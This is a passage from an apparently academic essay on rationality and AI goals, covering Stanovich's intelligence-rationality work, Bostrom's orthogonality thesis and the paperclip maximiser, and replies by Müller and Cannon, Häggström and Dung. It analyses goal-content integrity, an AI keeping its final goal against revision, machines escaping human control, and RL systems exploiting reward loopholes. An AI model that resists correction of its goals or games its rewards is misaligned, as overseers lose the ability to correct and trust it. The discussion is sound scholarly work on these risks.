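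The gap between intelligence and rationality may be smaller than Stanovich once thought. An earlier article from the British Psychological Society, *What intelligence tests miss*, gave correlations of only about .20 to .35 between intelligence and probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Later correlations might be higher because the tests were longer and more reliable. Even with the higher correlations, many intelligent people could still reason badly.

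Stanovich tells Kaufman that myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, has no correlation with intelligence. He bases this on research he describes in *The Bias That Divides Us*. If he is right, a highly intelligent smoker is as likely as a less intelligent one to favour evidence that smoking is harmless. His 2018 article lists myside bias among the things the battery assesses, though Makay lists it among the biases the battery misses.

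Kaufman objects that Stanovich rarely uses factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a common factor behind many test scores. When Kaufman uses it, he finds a very strong correlation between a general factor of intelligence and one of rationality. Stanovich replies that there is no general factor of rationality. He compares rationality to life stress, which researchers have defined by events such as divorce, job loss and a death in the family. These events make up the stress, so a death in the family is no reason to expect a divorce. He thinks rational thinking is likewise a collection of different skills, and says he regrets once constructing a composite score that suggested otherwise.

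Kaufman and Stanovich could both be right about the data. Suppose every component of rationality correlates at .5 with intelligence and the components have nothing else in common. Any two of them will then correlate at .25. Factor analysis would find a general factor behind the scores, and that factor would be intelligence. Yet intelligence would account for only a quarter of the variation in each component. Kaufman could find his strong correlation, and many intelligent people would still do badly on particular components. But Stanovich's reply also limits what he can claim, because if rationality is only a collection of skills, no single figure can show how much it differs from intelligence.

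None of the components of the test battery in Stanovich's 2018 article tests whether a goal is worth having. They cover errors such as being swayed by framing or vivid examples, ignoring base rates and failing to consider alternative hypotheses. The closest one covers giving too much weight to short-term rewards, but even this takes long-term well-being as the goal. The battery could therefore give a low score to someone who refuses Elster's imaginary pill, even though Elster considers her refusal rational.

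The correlations concern how well people reason about evidence and make decisions. The madman who wants a nuclear war might do both very well, so the correlations can't show whether more intelligent people have better goals.

Stanovich doubts that rationality can settle every disagreement about goals. In the same article, he argues that disputes over how much income inequality to accept are conflicts of values, because nobody knows the best level. He adds that it is myside bias to think everyone would agree with us if they were more rational. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the narrow theory might count Hitler as rational. If rationality can't settle some conflicts of values, he needs a way to distinguish those conflicts from desires that a broad theory should condemn, and rational integration doesn't provide one.

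## The paperclip maximiser: does intelligence constrain goals?

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions it alongside machines that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. He thinks any of them could be superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human. His orthogonality thesis says that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

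### What Bostrom means by intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is roughly instrumental rationality. Prediction also requires accurate beliefs, for example about where to find steel for paperclips, so a machine with this skill must be good at much of epistemic rationality too.

Bostrom makes no claim about rationality as a whole, because some philosophers use the word for something "normatively thicker". His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is an imaginary man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. To avoid a mild headache on Monday, he would accept agony the next day, although when Tuesday came he would mind it as much as anyone. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because he needs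 only to show that the man could still be very good at planning. The man could book all his dental work for Tuesdays and refuse the anaesthetic to save money, without ever making a mistake in his calculations.

Bostrom doesn't use Elster's terms, so matching their concepts is a matter of interpretation. Thicker rationality resembles Elster's broad theory because both assess desires. But Parfit objects to the man's indifference itself, whereas Elster would ask how the man came to have it. Elster could say that the indifference was not autonomous if hypnosis had caused it, but he might have no complaint if its history were unremarkable.

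Intelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't quite match thin rationality either. He notes that a clever bookmaker can take money from anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability, much as the dean took money from the academic with the three contracts. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker may have little reason to remove every inconsistency. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent and still fail Elster's test for thin rationality in small ways.

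### Possible, but not necessarily likely

The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. In that case, a machine could learn everything and still want only paperclips. Bostrom argues that the thesis could also be true if Hume was wrong. Even if believing that cruelty is wrong gives any agent some motive to avoid it, a machine might have a stronger desire for paperclips. It might also become highly intelligent without forming that belief, or have a mind so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

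Bostrom limits the thesis to what is possible in principle. He says in a footnote that it doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we like. Elsewhere in the paper he makes a separate point about engineering, suggesting that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

This limit matters because people have used the thesis to support predictions. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, recalls that the thesis once seemed to be a core reason for many people's predictions of doom, and mentions an earlier essay arguing that it carried no weight. The thesis does rule out the reassuring idea that a superintelligent machine would have to be benevolent, but it can't show that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser.

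### Does general intelligence include reflecting on goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the role of the thesis in an argument that AI could cause human extinction. They set out the argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
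3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A machine would escape human control because it had much more of the general intelligence that humans have. But any goal can go with any level of intelligence only if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

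They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, they think the premise about goals becomes doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worthwhile, and might stop. A machine that thought far better than humans should be able to do the same.

If intelligence means instrumental intelligence, the premise about losing control becomes doubtful instead. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they are no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A more dangerous Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a program able to think this far beyond the game should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no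 principled reason why it would have the first kind of thought and not the second.

They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, while the general has to keep working out which goals matter as the battle changes, and may decide to lose it in order to win the war. This comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because a general who gives up a battle for this reason is changing only the means to her goal of winning the war. A paperclip maximiser could be just as flexible about factories and steel while still aiming to make as many paperclips as possible.

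### Why a paperclip maximiser might keep its goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. If something prompted the paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips would result from pursuing each. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it would keep its goal.

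Bostrom expects agents with many different final goals to have a reason to preserve those goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it still wants it later. He calls this goal-content integrity.

This reasoning has exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser rewrites its goal because that yields more paperclips. Häggström notes that this might not work on a machine whose decision theory is designed to resist blackmail. Bostrom gives other exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will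 trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

Häggström also answers the charge that some thoughts are arbitrarily closed to the machine, by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and coming to believe it. A superintelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it will be too intelligent to believe it. Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the machine can see that the claim is false, other things being equal. If it means more suffering and less pleasure, the machine can agree that the claim is true and carry on, because it cares only about Go.

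Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to deny any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis concerns which goals an agent has. On this reading, a superintelligent machine could be the world's best writer of ethics papers and still have no wish to act on them.

This seems a good answer for a machine with a single goal. Stanovich's method is to evaluate some goals while relying on others, as the sailors on Neurath's boat stand on some planks while replacing others, and the paperclip maximiser has no other goals to rely on. A machine with several final goals would be more like John the smoker, who can weigh cigarettes against his health. If it valued paperclips, honesty and its makers' approval, it might well revise one of them after thinking about the others.

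Häggström also concedes that his reply to one objection is somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did so, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This answer assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of the kind he describes, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

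People sometimes change what they most care about, so Dung needs to explain why machines might not. He suggests comparing a machine's final goal with a basic biological drive. People don't revise their drives to eat and breathe, and the machine may be no more inclined to revise its desire for paperclips. The comparison has limits, because a hunger striker can act against the drive to eat for the sake of another goal, and the paperclip maximiser has no other goal. Dung also suggests that machines may get their goals from a process largely unrelated to their reasoning, in which case human experience would be a poor guide to machines' goals.

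### If there are moral truths

Häggström thinks his argument would fail if three contested views were all correct: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip maximiser will eventually learn that it shouldn't turn people into paperclips, and will stop wanting to. Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule it out.

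Some of these views have considerable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. Strong internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

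Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligent machine safe. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers about cruelty and feel no motive to avoid it. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but would say that his statements aren't genuine moral judgments, perhaps because he lacks the full concept of "ought". By the same reasoning, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgment, and it could still have planned the whole operation perfectly.

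A defender of the Tall Order could reply that a machine which can't make genuine moral judgments isn't superintelligent. That would save the claim by changing what "superintelligent" means. Bostrom's worry would remain, because a machine could lack whatever faculty moral judgment requires and still outwit us.

To make the reply more than a matter of words, someone would have to show that planning and moral motivation tend to develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton bases this partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, most superintelligent machines might be moral. This would be compatible with Bostrom's thesis but make the paperclip maximiser much less worrying.

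Acting on moral truths might not benefit humans, either. Häggström describes a passage in Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, about what would follow if maximising pleasure were the right thing to do. A moral machine might then rearrange all available matter, including us, into whatever form produced the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine does this to nearly all of the accessible universe but leaves humans the Milky Way.

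### Irrational goals and impossible goals

The claim that wanting only paperclips is irrational is easy to confuse with the claim that no highly intelligent agent could want only paperclips, or that it would soon stop. Either could be true without the other. If Parfit is right, the man who ignores future Tuesdays has an irrational preference, but he still has it. Conversely, engineers might find that they can't train a capable machine to want only paperclips, but that would be a fact about training and wouldn't show that the goal was irrational.

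To get from "this goal is irrational" to "an intelligent agent would drop it", we need to assume that skill at prediction and planning brings both the ability to notice that a goal is irrational and a motive to change it. Müller and Cannon give some reason to expect the ability. Häggström and Dung mostly grant the ability but deny that the motive must follow.

The paperclip maximiser may even meet some broad standards of rationality. The machine wants paperclips, and since wanting them leads to more of them, it also prefers to go on wanting them. Its first-order and second-order preferences agree, so it has the rational integration that John lacks. Elster would ask where its desire came from. If a programmer typed it in, the machine played no part in forming it, and Elster might say that the desire isn't autonomous. But the machine could agree and still have no reason, given its own preferences,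 to want anything else.

### A machine that can reject its values

In *Existentialist risk and value misalignment* (2024), the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen use Stanovich's work to reach a more worrying conclusion about reflection. As Stanovich summarises their argument in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, human-like intelligence requires what the philosopher Charles Taylor called strong evaluation, the kind of higher-order assessment of one's desires that John carries out. A being capable of it can make "existential choices", which change what it most deeply values. A truly human-like AI could therefore end up with values quite different from its earlier ones. Blackman introduces their view more bluntly in *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with them, saying that aligning such a machine with our values is impossible because the intelligence we gave it would leave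 it free to reject them.

Müller and Cannon see reflection as a reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine would keep a terrible goal. Tubert and Tiehen's argument implies that if reflection can lead a machine to stop wanting paperclips, it may also lead the machine to stop wanting to help people.

Stanovich endorses the argument, calling its implication "frightening" and saying that it follows directly from *The Robot's Rebellion*. But he first says that human-like AI might have misaligned values, and then that it necessarily would. A capacity to change one's values implies only the risk. John could decide that he no longer cares about his grandchildren, but he may never do so.

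The best reply to Tubert and Tiehen is probably to apply Häggström's argument about the paperclip maximiser to a machine with good goals. A machine that wants people to flourish would judge a change to its goal by whether it would help them flourish, and would usually keep the goal it has. Its freedom to choose other values would be harmless as long as it had no reason to choose them.

Tubert and Tiehen could answer that an existential choice is one that a person's present values don't settle. Bostrom discusses a case of this sort, in which someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that the person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent. On this explanation, the person's old values guide the change to new ones. It is hard to say whether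 every deep change in values works like this, and a machine built to be like us might be able to change its values in whichever way we can.

Their argument also covers only machines with human-like intelligence in the required sense. A machine could surpass us at science and strategy without ever asking whether its desires are worth having, which would make it a very capable wanton in Frankfurt's sense. Some people would regard that as a defect. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that it is important to build AIs that can do this kind of philosophy, because they will face questions that humans can't answer for them.

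Häggström pictures the disagreement using an idea he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. As an agent revises its final goal, the goal traces a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if Bostrom's thesis is right, whereas every path ends at the same place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There may instead be a limited number of end points, in which case designers would need to start a machine's goal near a good one. Häggström also mentions that the paths may never settle, which is the possibility that should trouble anyone persuaded by Tubert and Tiehen.

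### What trained systems show

Dung thinks that current AI research gives some support to Bostrom's thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Its designers choose the rule that assigns the rewards. They can usually change this rule and train an equally skilful system to pursue something else, provided that rewards aren't too rare for the system to learn from.

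Systems trained in this way can also be very good at pursuing something pointless. In video games, they often find a loophole that lets them earn rewards without playing the game as intended, such as by moving in circles forever. More skill doesn't make this behaviour more worthwhile, and it may make the system better at finding the loophole.

This evidence bears on whether a capable system can have a strange goal, not on whether that goal is irrational. It is limited even on the first question, because it assumes that a system's goal is whatever its reward rule favours. Dung defends this assumption by using a modest notion of a goal as a pattern in behaviour. He also leaves open whether designers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligent machine with just any reward. Some abilities might be learnable only by systems that pursue certain kinds of goal.

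Developers train commercial language models first on text and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the reward rule may not account for everything the models pursue. Dung notes that it is harder to say what a system's final goal would be if it learned by methods other than reinforcement learning, and that some philosophers doubt whether a system trained purely to imitate examples could have goals at all.

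The game-playing systems also don't test Müller and Cannon's main point. A program that moves in circles has never considered whether to stop, so its persistence can't show what a reflective agent would do. A closer test would need a system that understands the case against its goal, can change how it behaves, and has been trained to pursue the goal anyway.
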